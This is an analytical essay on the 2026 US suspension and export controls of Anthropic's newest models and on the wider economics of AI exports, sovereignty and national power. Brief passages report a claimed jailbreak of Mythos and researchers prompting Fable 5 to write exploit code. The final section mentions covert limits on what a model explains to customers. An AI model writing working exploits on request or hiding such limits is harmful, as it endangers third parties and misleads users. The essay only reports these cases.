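On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asked AI developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days to test their most advanced models before release. A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners. According to an official in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the administration had tried to get Anthropic to hold the models back.

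On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before sending either model abroad or giving any foreign national access to it. American export law can treat giving a foreigner access inside the country as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

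Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. Its older models, including Opus 4.8, stayed on sale. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. It said recalling models over flaws this narrow would stop nearly all new releases across the industry.

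The official told Axios that another company had claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, or bypassed its safeguards. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), however, the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

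Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reached a similar conclusion after reviewing an analysis of the Amazon research. He saw no risk beyond those that other public models, including Chinese ones, already posed. If the aim was to beat China, he said, the order was "about the dumbest thing they could possibly do", according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, blamed Anthropic's Dario Amodei for alarming officials in April, though he thought there was some truth in the warning.

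On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, stayed offline.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol the same day, but only to about 20 customers. The Trump administration had to approve each of them, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes a milder arrangement, in which the government asked for a limited release and OpenAI told it who was taking part. OpenAI objected to making this arrangement permanent because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and partners abroad. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, complained that officials were choosing companies one at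 a time, with no law, process or oversight.

The export controls ended on 30 June. Lutnick announced that exporting the models no longer required a licence and cited a new evaluation of the risk that they would reach the wrong hands, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, nearly three weeks after it went offline.

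OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 Sol to the public on 9 July, after the administration approved a broad release. Quartz (2026) reports that the treasury secretary, the national cyber director and Lutnick all took part in the decision. Mythos 5 was still available only to American organisations, although exporting it no longer required a licence. Anthropic had said it was coordinating with the government on extending access to other partners, so foreign organisations were still waiting on talks between Anthropic and the US government.

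### Who held the leverage

The American government ordered the cutoff, which Anthropic didn't want and which cost it sales. The government had more leverage over Anthropic than over any other company. When the controls ended, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to work alongside its testers, and computing power for its research. Some of this continued work the two had done together for nearly two years, so the order doesn't fully explain the promises. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and Bove points out that the government's power to switch off Anthropic's models was a risk to that plan.

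The order contained no demands for allied governments. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) suggests that the administration may have wanted to stop Fable 5 for everyone, including Americans, and used export controls because they were available. If so, allies lost access as a side effect, which may have worried them more than a deliberate threat, since they could do nothing to satisfy the administration.

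A government can also threaten a bigger loss than a company can. If Anthropic cuts off a customer, the customer can go to OpenAI, but the American government can restrict both (the last row of the table). The government doesn't lose the revenue directly, so a cut-off costs it less than it costs the seller. Even if Anthropic had guaranteed a British hospital uninterrupted service, the hospital would still have lost Fable 5 on 12 June.

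Allies can try to make the dependence less one-sided. AI Frontiers recommends building data centres in Europe that American developers need. It points out that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month to rent capacity from xAI, a direct competitor. If Anthropic served much of the world from European data centres, cutting off Europe would put Anthropic's own computing at risk. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) agrees that hosting data centres could help France negotiate with Washington, but warns that it wouldn't stop anyone from switching off an American service.

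### What allies lost, announced and built

Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when customers lost access, so hardly anyone could have come to depend on it, although Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost the model. AI Frontiers expected little economic harm in the short run because GPT-5.5 and open models could do most of the same work. In the starting case above, a customer that spends 19 days back on an older model worth 80 a year loses about 1, assuming no switching costs.

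Politicians were reacting mainly to the possible effects of a later cut-off. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, said, "We will have done something wrong if we just accept this," according to a story in the Grenada Chronicle. The Decoder reported that the European Commission warned that such measures must "not be discriminatory". Some European researchers wanted a large joint investment in European AI, while others thought that Europe couldn't compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy.

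Many governments and companies have since announced plans for "sovereign AI", meaning models, computing power and data that another country can't cut off. Some of these plans predate the order, and most have not yet been carried out.

| Response | When it became public in 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU plan for €422 billion of investment over ten years | 3 June | Proposal without settled financing |
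| Lumen Sovereign, a British model | 8 June | Project with corporate partners |
| French government's €655 million for AI | By 17 June | Announced funding |
| Microsoft's multibillion-dollar deal for Mistral's computing in Europe | July | Commitment |
| Mistral's target of up to one gigawatt of European computing by 2030 | August | Plan |
| Mistral Large 4 | October | Finished model that customers can download |

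The EU plan covers chips, data centres, cloud services and open-source software as well as AI. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, puts the total at $490 billion, or about $49 billion a year. By the third quarter, Anthropic alone was spending at an annual rate of about $39 billion on compute and infrastructure. About 90% of European cloud contracts would stay open to suppliers from anywhere, including American ones.

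The French commitment is much smaller. Atlantico's *Mistral peut-il sauver l'Europe de son retard sur l'IA ?* (2026) calls it derisory, and it would cover about a week of Anthropic's spending. In Britain, the start-up Cosine signed up BT, HSBC and the arms maker BAE for Lumen Sovereign, which it plans to train on a British supercomputer, according to Constantin's *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* (2026). The British government's Sovereign AI Fund is putting hundreds of millions of pounds into the chip start-up Fractile, according to a newspaper report cited in Telecompaper's *UK Sovereign AI Fund invests in AI chip start-up Fractile*.

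The French developer Mistral has the most to show so far. Saillofest's *Avec son nouveau modèle, Mistral place la France au troisième rang mondial* (2026) reports that Mistral's Large 4 moved France into third place among countries for model capability. Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026) reports that organisations can run the model on their own servers and that it has advanced coding and cyber-defence abilities. But Mistral was already Europe's leading developer before June and would surely have released a new model anyway, so Large 4 is weak evidence that the cut-off sped anything up.

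Europe's new computing capacity may also bring new dependence. *Microsoft's multibillion-dollar Mistral deal gives regulated industries European alternative to US-controlled AI* (Hsiao, 2026) describes the deal as an answer to customers who don't want American companies to control their data, but Microsoft, an American company, is supplying the money. *Концепция европейского ИИ-суверенитета Mistral AI включает создание 1 ГВт мощностей* (ServerNews, 2026) reports that Mistral's plans for European sovereignty include offering Chinese language models.

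Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power alone can match American or Chinese AI, but that a group could keep a meaningful choice of technology. A shared model could reduce American leverage without being the best in the world. In the table's last row, raising the substitute from 65 to 80 cuts the later yearly loss from 35 to 20.

### Why large customers spread their purchases

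Companies moved faster than governments. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that one company was moving its document review from Claude to a model built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. Harvey, a legal software company that has OpenAI as an investor, used to customise closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for its product. It has now trained its own model on top of Moonshot's Kimi K3, and said the model beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks.

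AT&T still uses the leading models for hard work such as writing code, but sends simpler jobs to cheaper open models. After it began using software that chooses a model for each job, the cost of some advanced tasks fell by as much as 56% while quality fell by 2%, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*.

All of these changes reduce the harm a cut-off could do, but the companies probably made them mainly to save money. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and Gizmodo cites a *Financial Times* report that its adoption levelled off because businesses were tired of paying so much. AT&T's savings alone would justify the change.

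Governments have less reason to choose a supplier on price alone, because a hospital system or an army can't shut down for three weeks while two parties in Washington settle a dispute. They also change suppliers more slowly. A seller could therefore lose its leverage over software companies within months but keep it over public services for years.

### How using leverage weakens it

Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Nolan that unilateral control might give the United States more leverage in the short term but encourage allies to depend on it less in the long term. To see why, suppose the customer in the starting case can pay 1 a year to keep a second supplier connected, which cuts its switching cost from 15 to 3. This saves 12 if a cut-off comes, so it is worthwhile only if the customer puts the yearly chance of a cut-off above 1 in 12, or about 8%. A customer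 that put the chance at 2% wouldn't sign the second contract. After June 2026, the same customer might raise its estimate to 10% and sign.

That contract lowers the most the seller could extract in the first year from 35 to 23. It also lets the buyer move work to the second supplier more easily when prices change, so the seller may lose revenue even if it never makes another threat. Lower revenue would reduce the extra growth that sales bring the leader in the earlier model of the gap between leader and follower.

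Restraint doesn't fully solve the problem, because customers can see the risk before anyone acts on it. The EU plan and the British project both came before 12 June. The French council also lists earlier warnings, such as Adobe's 2019 decision to suspend its services in Venezuela after an American executive order. A French judge at the International Criminal Court lost access to American digital services after the United States imposed sanctions on him in 2025. But those cases affected a country under sanctions and one person, while the events of June affected close allies.

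How much this matters depends on how long the lead has to last. Allies may need many years to build models and data centres that match American ones. A country that expects AI to settle the balance of power within two years may be willing to use up leverage that would otherwise have lasted twenty. If it expects a long competition, it loses a lot by driving customers away. The June order was a poor use of leverage in either case, because it gave every ally a reason to find other suppliers and won no concession from any of them.

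The United States had also been trying to draw allies closer. Pax Silica, its alliance for chip supply chains and advanced manufacturing, includes Japan, South Korea, Britain and Israel, and India joined in February. In June, these governments had reason to ask whether relying on American technology meant accepting that they could suddenly lose access to it.

### Hosted access and licensed weights

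The government could make Fable 5 unavailable within hours only because the model ran on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled. If a European bank had licensed the weights and run the model on its own computers, the order could have made it illegal to pass the weights on, but the government could not have switched off the bank's copy. The seller could have sued or refused to supply the next version.

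A seller that refuses to provide the next version gains some leverage over the customer, but only later. Suppose the seller's newest model and the best substitute each gain 20 in value every year, while the licensed weights stay at 100. The customer keeps using the old weights until the substitute is clearly better, then pays 15 to switch.

| Loss after a cut-off | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
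|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | 35 | 20 | 20 | 75 |
| Licensed weights | 0 | 20 | 35 | 55 |

A seller can threaten a hosted customer with immediate loss of access, but a customer that has the weights would lose nothing for a year and could use that time to prepare. It would lose even less if it could improve the weights itself. Faster AI progress makes the customer's copy fall behind newer models sooner, which restores some of the seller's leverage.

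A seller that wants leverage should therefore host its models, and a buyer that fears leverage should pay extra for weights or choose an open model. Moonshot and Alibaba cannot recall downloaded weights, so customers who take open weights from China gain the same protection against those companies that the bank would gain against Anthropic.

American companies may still supply much of what these customers need. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* points out that a Chinese model may run on an American cloud company's servers and on chips from Nvidia or AMD. The American government could stop the cloud company from serving a foreign customer as quickly as it stopped Anthropic. A customer that owns its servers is much harder to cut off, because its installed chips would keep working even if the government banned sales of new ones to it.

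## Whether AI exports spread economic power between countries

A country that imports AI can become both richer and more dependent on the country that sells it. Its factories may produce more with American AI than without it, even if the US government could cut off the service at any time. Whether such gains shrink America's share of the world economy depends on how much AI speeds up growth, where new factories are built and who keeps the profits.

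### Davidson's argument

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce more than 99% of the world's output without attacking anyone. He calls the piece speculative and holds its conclusions tentatively.

Economies have so far grown at fairly steady rates. If the American economy is eight times the size of Britain's and both grow by 2% a year, it stays eight times as large. Davidson thinks this would change once AI and robots could do all human work. A country can't quickly turn money into more workers, but it could turn it into more AI and robots, whose output would pay for still more. Growth would then speed up as the economy got bigger.

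He illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is an economy's size at the start, t is the number of years and k sets how strongly size affects growth. An economy of size Y grows at the rate kY. If k is 0.001, an economy of size 25 starts out growing by 2.5% a year and a trading bloc of size 75 by 7.5%. The formula reaches infinity when kY₀t equals 1, which happens after 40 years for the country and 13.3 years for the bloc.

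| Year | Country that starts at 25 | Bloc that starts at 75 | Bloc's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 75 | 75% |
| 5 | 29 | 120 | 81% |
| 10 | 33 | 300 | 90% |
| 13 | 37 | 3,000 | 99% |

This is a toy equation, since a real economy would run short of land, energy or materials long before it reached infinity. Davidson also acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much.

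Even if the equation is right, the United States can't pull away by itself with its current share of world output, which is about a quarter. If it stopped trading and everyone else carried on, it would be the country in the table and the others would be the bloc. A country or bloc needs more than half of world output to pull away, which the United States and its allies already have together. Davidson also thinks the United States might reach that share alone, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. A share of 25% can't rise eightfold, but if the ratio of American to foreign output did, the American share would be about 73%.

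Refusing to trade also reduces the bloc's own output. If the two economies in the table traded freely and grew as one economy of size 100, the bloc's three quarters would grow to 150 after five years instead of 120. By shutting the other country out, the bloc raises its share from 75% to 81% but produces a fifth less than it would with free trade.

Real economies also need things they don't make, such as ASML's lithography machines. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third of its former level. The leader would still have more than half of what was left, and if its economy could double in weeks, it might accept the loss. He thinks a gradual separation is more likely. The leader could also threaten to end trade to get terms that let it keep pulling ahead.

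Members of a winning bloc might worry that some of them will be left behind later. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. Davidson doesn't think this worry would stop a bloc with a shared ideology, or a single country whose government can prevent a breakaway.

### A German factory that uses American AI

One objection that Davidson finds fairly convincing is that followers can copy the leader's technology. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades partly by adopting technology that already existed. To prevent this, a leader would have to block sales that make it richer, and its own companies would be competing to make those sales.

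In Davidson's main example, workers in a German factory follow instructions from American AI to build better products, such as robots, with their existing machines. AI labour is worth most when it has factories, workers and materials to direct, and most of those are outside the United States. The new robots would therefore often start out in Germany, where they could build the next ones. He expects most manufacturing to be outside the United States even if America has a big lead in AI.

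Who keeps the gains depends on how many companies sell the AI. Suppose the AI raises the value of a factory's yearly output by €200 million, and the seller spends €20 million a year on computing to provide it.

| Sellers | Price of the AI | Seller's profit | Factory's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | €200 million | €180 million | 0 |
| A leader, and a rival whose AI would add €150 million | €70 million | €50 million | €130 million |
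| Two with equally good AI | €20 million | 0 | €180 million |

In the middle row, the rival would sell at its cost of €20 million, leaving the factory with a gain of €130 million. The leader has to offer the factory the same gain, so it can charge at most €70 million. At a profit tax of 30%, the German government would collect nothing from the factory's gain in the top row, €39 million in the middle row and €54 million in the bottom row. Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models are roughly level, so today's market is probably closer to the bottom row than the top.

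The factory is in Germany in all three cases, even the one where an American company takes all the profit. If relations broke down, the machines and the people who had learned to run them would still be in Germany.

Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely way this would happen is that the United States and its allies extend their controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power might also try it. He thinks the United States is less likely to try to leave other democracies behind, because doing so would make Americans poorer and go against values many of them hold.

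### Kokotajlo's replies

Kokotajlo, who had argued in 2019 that a leading AI project could widen its lead over rivals, thought Davidson was overestimating how fast followers could copy. If AI made American industry progress at 100 times the normal speed, German engineers who took apart an American product would still work at human speed. A copy that took them a year to make would be out of date by the equivalent of a century of normal progress.

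Davidson answered that working out a design from a finished product should be easier than inventing the product, and that Germans would have AI too, since they could buy it from American or Chinese companies. Kokotajlo replied that an AI six months behind might be of little use in such a fast race. In *AI 2027*, a scenario he helped write, when the leader's progress has sped up 100-fold, a project six months behind still has AI that is worse at research than the best human researchers.

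Better AI would help the engineers a lot but wouldn't close the gap. If it made them 20 times as fast, they would finish the copy in 18 days, but in that time American industry would make as much progress as it used to make in five years.

Davidson accepted that a six-month lead could be very large at that speed. But he expected improvements in AI software to slow down eventually. Germany would then have AI about as good as America's, and could catch up if building the new industry still took years. Kokotajlo expected the software and industrial booms to overlap, so the leader would already have more than half of the world's useful production by the time software improvements slowed. He thought that China, or perhaps even Israel, could outgrow the rest of the world with a six-month lead.

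Much of their disagreement is about how fast factories and robots could multiply. A country with a six-month head start would have four times as many as an otherwise equal follower if they doubled every three months, but only 19% more if they doubled every two years. Nobody has built factories that reproduce themselves at anywhere near the faster rate, so Kokotajlo's conclusion depends on a much bolder assumption.

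They also disagreed about what it means to have the robots on German soil. Kokotajlo pointed out that European colonisers built factories, mines and railways in Africa, America and India without making the people there powerful. Davidson found the comparison chilling, but noted that the German government could tax what the factories produced. Kokotajlo doubted that tax money would help much if the leader refused to sell its best technology.

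Davidson also argued that an American company that used its AI to invent products would have a strong reason to stop German customers from copying them. A company that only sold AI to inventors would have less reason to, because it would earn money from both the American inventors and the Germans who copied their work. The American government would then have to step in if it wanted American inventors to keep the profits.

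### Economic estimates of who gains

Most economic models assume much slower change. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Meets Trade*, estimate how much AI will add to income per person over ten years in the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and in the G20. They first calculate each industry's productivity gain as

gain = gain per task × share of tasks AI can help with × rise in adoption.

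The estimate uses a productivity gain of 30% per task, based on experiments in jobs such as coding and customer service. If AI could help with half of the tasks in banking, and the share of banks using it rose by 40 percentage points over the decade, productivity in banking would rise by 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 6%.

They then put these gains into a model of world trade that covers 76 countries and 45 industries. When AI makes an industry more productive, its prices fall, which helps the industry's customers everywhere and hurts foreign competitors that haven't adopted AI.

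| Scenario | Addition to yearly growth in income per person, OECD countries |
|---|---|
| Slow adoption, AI as capable as in 2023 | 0.03 to 0.4 percentage points |
| Medium adoption, more capable AI | 0.1 to 0.95 points |
| Fast adoption, more capable AI | 0.2 to 1.2 points |
| One country doesn't adopt AI but all others do | About 0.03 points for the median country |

A country gains little if it only buys cheaper goods and services from countries that use AI, as the last row shows. Its exporters lose so many sales that the loss nearly cancels out the benefit of cheaper imports. Britain, which depends heavily on finance, and Israel, which exports a lot of computer services, would each lose about 0.2 points a year through weaker competitiveness.

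In this model, a country can adopt AI without building any, so a German factory that uses Claude counts as an adopter. The results suggest that exporting AI services spreads income much more effectively than exporting the things AI helps to make. Adoption also explains most of the differences in how much countries gain from AI. If every country used AI as much as the United States, even those that gain least would add about 0.7 percentage points to their annual productivity growth, compared with about 0.1 at their expected adoption rates.

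Companies may also learn to use AI from foreign suppliers that already use it. When Filippucci and colleagues assume this learning is as strong as past studies of patents suggest, it makes little difference. When they make it about six times as strong, Mexico's gain triples and Greece's rises by 30 to 40%, but the ranking of countries barely changes. Mexico gains so much because it starts from low adoption and trades heavily with the United States.

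The model leaves out the companies that produce AI and their profits. It assumes that competition passes the benefits on to users, as in the bottom row of the factory table. If one seller could charge whatever its AI was worth, much of the importers' gain would go to the United States. The estimates also use 2019 trade data and don't allow growth to speed up as economies get larger.

Under these assumptions, a country that gains 0.95 points a year ends the decade only about 9% further ahead of one that gains 0.1. That gap would matter to voters and finance ministers, but it is far smaller than the one in Davidson's scenario, where the leader produces 99% of world output.

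Past technologies suggest that access alone won't make countries equal. The economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri studied 25 technologies over two centuries and found that new technologies now reach poor countries sooner than they used to, but the gap in how heavily countries use them has widened. The gains can also differ among rich countries. Computers and the internet added 1 to 1.5 percentage points a year to American productivity growth from 1995 to 2005, but much less in Europe, where businesses such as retailers were slower to adopt them.

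### Ding's theory of diffusion

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding treats this kind of difference as central to national power. He argues that general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computing, matter more through their slow spread across the whole economy. Many other accounts of the rise of great powers focus instead on which country invents first and dominates the newest industries. In his account, the country that spreads the technology best at home gains most, and doing so takes many ordinary engineers as well as a few brilliant inventors.

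In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding credits the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through many American industries, helped by schools that trained large numbers of mechanical engineers. In the 1980s, Japan excelled in semiconductors and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It didn't, which Ding attributes to the wider spread of computing in the United States.

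An importer could gain more from AI than the exporter if it uses AI more widely. For example, if the leader's AI adds 10% to output wherever companies use it, but they use it in only 30% of the leader's economy, the leader's total output rises by 3%. If another country buys a slightly older model that adds 8% and uses it in 60% of its economy, its output rises by 4.8%.

In Ding's view, the United States risks less by selling AI abroad than by using it badly at home. But allies and rivals can also gain power by adopting AI widely, even if they have no leading AI developer. His theory rests on a few historical cases that historians could explain differently. None of the technologies in those cases could do its own research, so the cases may be a poor guide if AI begins to improve itself quickly.

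Leicht, in *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, gives a reason to think the best models will matter more than Ding's cases suggest. In financial trading or cyber defence, a country's AI has to beat its opponents' AI, so a model that was good enough a year ago may now lose every time. Leicht also expects American developers to serve American customers first if computing power is scarce.

Leicht still thinks most countries would be foolish to respond by shutting out American AI. A country that made its companies use a worse domestic model would raise their costs, and would then have to protect them from foreign competition too. South Korea and Taiwan protected their industries and later succeeded abroad, but they were growing faster than the rest of the world at the time. Europe would probably be growing more slowly, so its protected companies would fall further behind. The trade estimates support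 Leicht, since countries that don't use AI gain almost nothing.

### Exporting widely or holding back

President Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program in July 2025. Groups of companies put together packages of chips, cloud services, models, security and applications, and the government helps sell them abroad. Supporters want foreign countries to build on American technology before they build on China's. They expect this to bring in revenue and make American products the standard that later buyers choose.

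By July 2026 the Commerce Department had received 78 applications to its AI export program, three times as many as it had expected, according to NewKerala's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). David Fogel, a Commerce official, called competition with China a race America must win. In November the department chose the first 33 packages and said companies could apply from 30 November for help with particular foreign sales, according to Sina's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026). Government support remains conditional even for the chosen packages, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia Among More Than Two Dozen* (2026).

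Other agencies and deals serve the same goal. In August the State Department started a programme to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies (PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026)). In November the Commerce Department agreed to let Qatar buy tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced American chips, as U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) announced. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's name for AI.)

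The number of applications to the American AI exports programme doesn't show that it is increasing exports, because companies have every reason to ask for help with sales they would make anyway. A subsidised loan for a data centre that Microsoft had already decided to build, for example, would cost taxpayers money without winning America another customer. *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argues that the government should use the programme to pursue national goals instead of approving such deals.

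The argument about standards is stronger for chips than for models. Programmers have written a huge amount of software for Nvidia's chips, and moving it to another maker's chips takes work. Switching between AI models is much easier, so selling a country one model may do little to secure the next sale.

People who favour restriction worry most about what foreign buyers could build. A competitor could train its models on chips sold to a friendly country, or a Chinese company could get them through a middleman. While chips are scarce, each one that goes abroad is one an American developer can't use. The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last week, in January 2025, expanding controls on both chips and model weights. The Trump administration began withdrawing the rule that May, two days before companies had to comply, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim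 Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

Refusing to sell would also hurt the United States, because American companies would lose revenue and some buyers would turn to Chinese suppliers. For now, Chinese developers are so short of computing power that they would struggle to serve many of those buyers. Restrictions therefore hurt the United States less than they would if China had chips to spare. The government can also combine the two policies by selling to allies but not to China, which is close to how Davidson thinks a bloc is most likely to outgrow its rivals.

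### Services, rented computing and chips

A country can import AI by paying to use a model, renting computers or buying chips. These options give it very different abilities.

| Export | What the buyer can do | What it has if the sales stop |
|---|---|---|
| Model services | Use the seller's model | Past answers and experience |
| Rented computing | Train and run its own models | The models it has trained |
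| Chips | Train and run models, and rent computing to others | Working chips, but no replacements |

At $40 per million tokens, $170 million buys about 4 trillion tokens of output from Claude Fable 5.2. A company could do a great deal of office work with those tokens, but it wouldn't own a model afterwards. At the chip prices assumed earlier, the same sum would rent enough computing for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, which is more than most of the Claude models released in 2026 took, according to Anthropic's chief science officer. The buyer would keep the resulting model, but it would also need skilled researchers and much more computing for experiments.

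A government that wants its allies to be productive but not to become competitors should therefore prefer to sell them model services, while an ally that wants more independence should prefer to buy chips. Chips also let the buyer decide who uses the computing power, which the United States has been trying to control since November.

### The November 2026 computing rule

Chinese companies already needed an American licence to buy advanced AI chips, even for use abroad, but they could rent the same chips in someone else's data centre in a country such as Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out a rule, in force since 19 November, that aims to close this gap.

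Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will supply a significant volume of computing to certain companies. The rule covers companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau, or in a group of countries under American arms restrictions that includes China. Officials will decide applications case by case. A data centre already serving such companies has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if it wants to continue. Otherwise it risks losing future access to American chips. The rule exempts systems that recommend products in online shops and posts on social media.

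The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the government sees a high risk that chips will be passed on to someone else. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent don't need one if they meet reporting requirements. As a result, an American cloud company can equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. The host country may get the data centre and the jobs, but American companies are likely to own more of the computing capacity.

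The same rule formally ended the Biden administration's Diffusion Rule, which had never been enforced. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) repeated that the agency wants the world to adopt American technology for legitimate commercial purposes. The agency is trying to increase exports and stop Chinese developers from benefiting, and the same Malaysian data centre can affect both goals.

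According to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*, Chinese developers are under pressure from both the US government and their American rivals, which are restricting the methods they have long relied on. This pressure could slow their releases. Moonshot, for example, would need at least twice as long between major releases if it lost all its overseas computing, according to an estimate in The Business Times.

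Longer gaps between releases would leave Moonshot's customers further behind, even if each new model were still only three months behind the best closed model on release. With a release every six months, the lag would grow from three months to nine before the next model arrived, for an average of six. With a release every 12 months, it would grow to 15, for an average of nine. The actual loss could be smaller, because officials may grant some licences and some data centres may hide their customers. It could be larger if the new models were weaker as well as later.

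### Signs that exports are spreading power

Who owns the machines is a much better guide to whether a country is gaining economic power than how much it spends on American AI. Suppose a data centre in Malaysia makes $1.5 billion a year in profit. If an American company owns it and pays Malaysia's standard 24% tax on profits, Malaysia collects $360 million. If Malaysians own it, the whole $1.5 billion stays in the country. Foreigners can also buy shares in American AI companies, which gives them some of the profit but almost no control over who can use the models.

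Tax receipts show how much a host country gains from foreign-owned machines. A government that attracts a data centre by exempting it from tax for 20 years may get little benefit except some construction work, along with a heavier load on its power grid. The German factory would probably be worth more to its host, because it would employ more people and sell products made there.

Local research shows whether a country could keep improving without the seller. If German engineers use American AI to design the next robot and own the patents, Germany gains know-how as well as income. If the AI gives them assembly instructions but refuses to explain the design, they may be no closer to building a robot of their own. Davidson raises the possibility that American companies could tell their AI not to help foreigners copy their technology. Customers would find such a policy hard to detect if the limits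 were covert, like those Anthropic briefly put on Fable 5.

Finally, prices show how sellers and buyers are dividing the gains from AI. If German manufacturers produce much more with AI while its price stays close to the cost of computing, they are keeping most of the gains. If the price rises after they have rebuilt their factories around one model, and very few switch to another, much of the new income is going to the seller.
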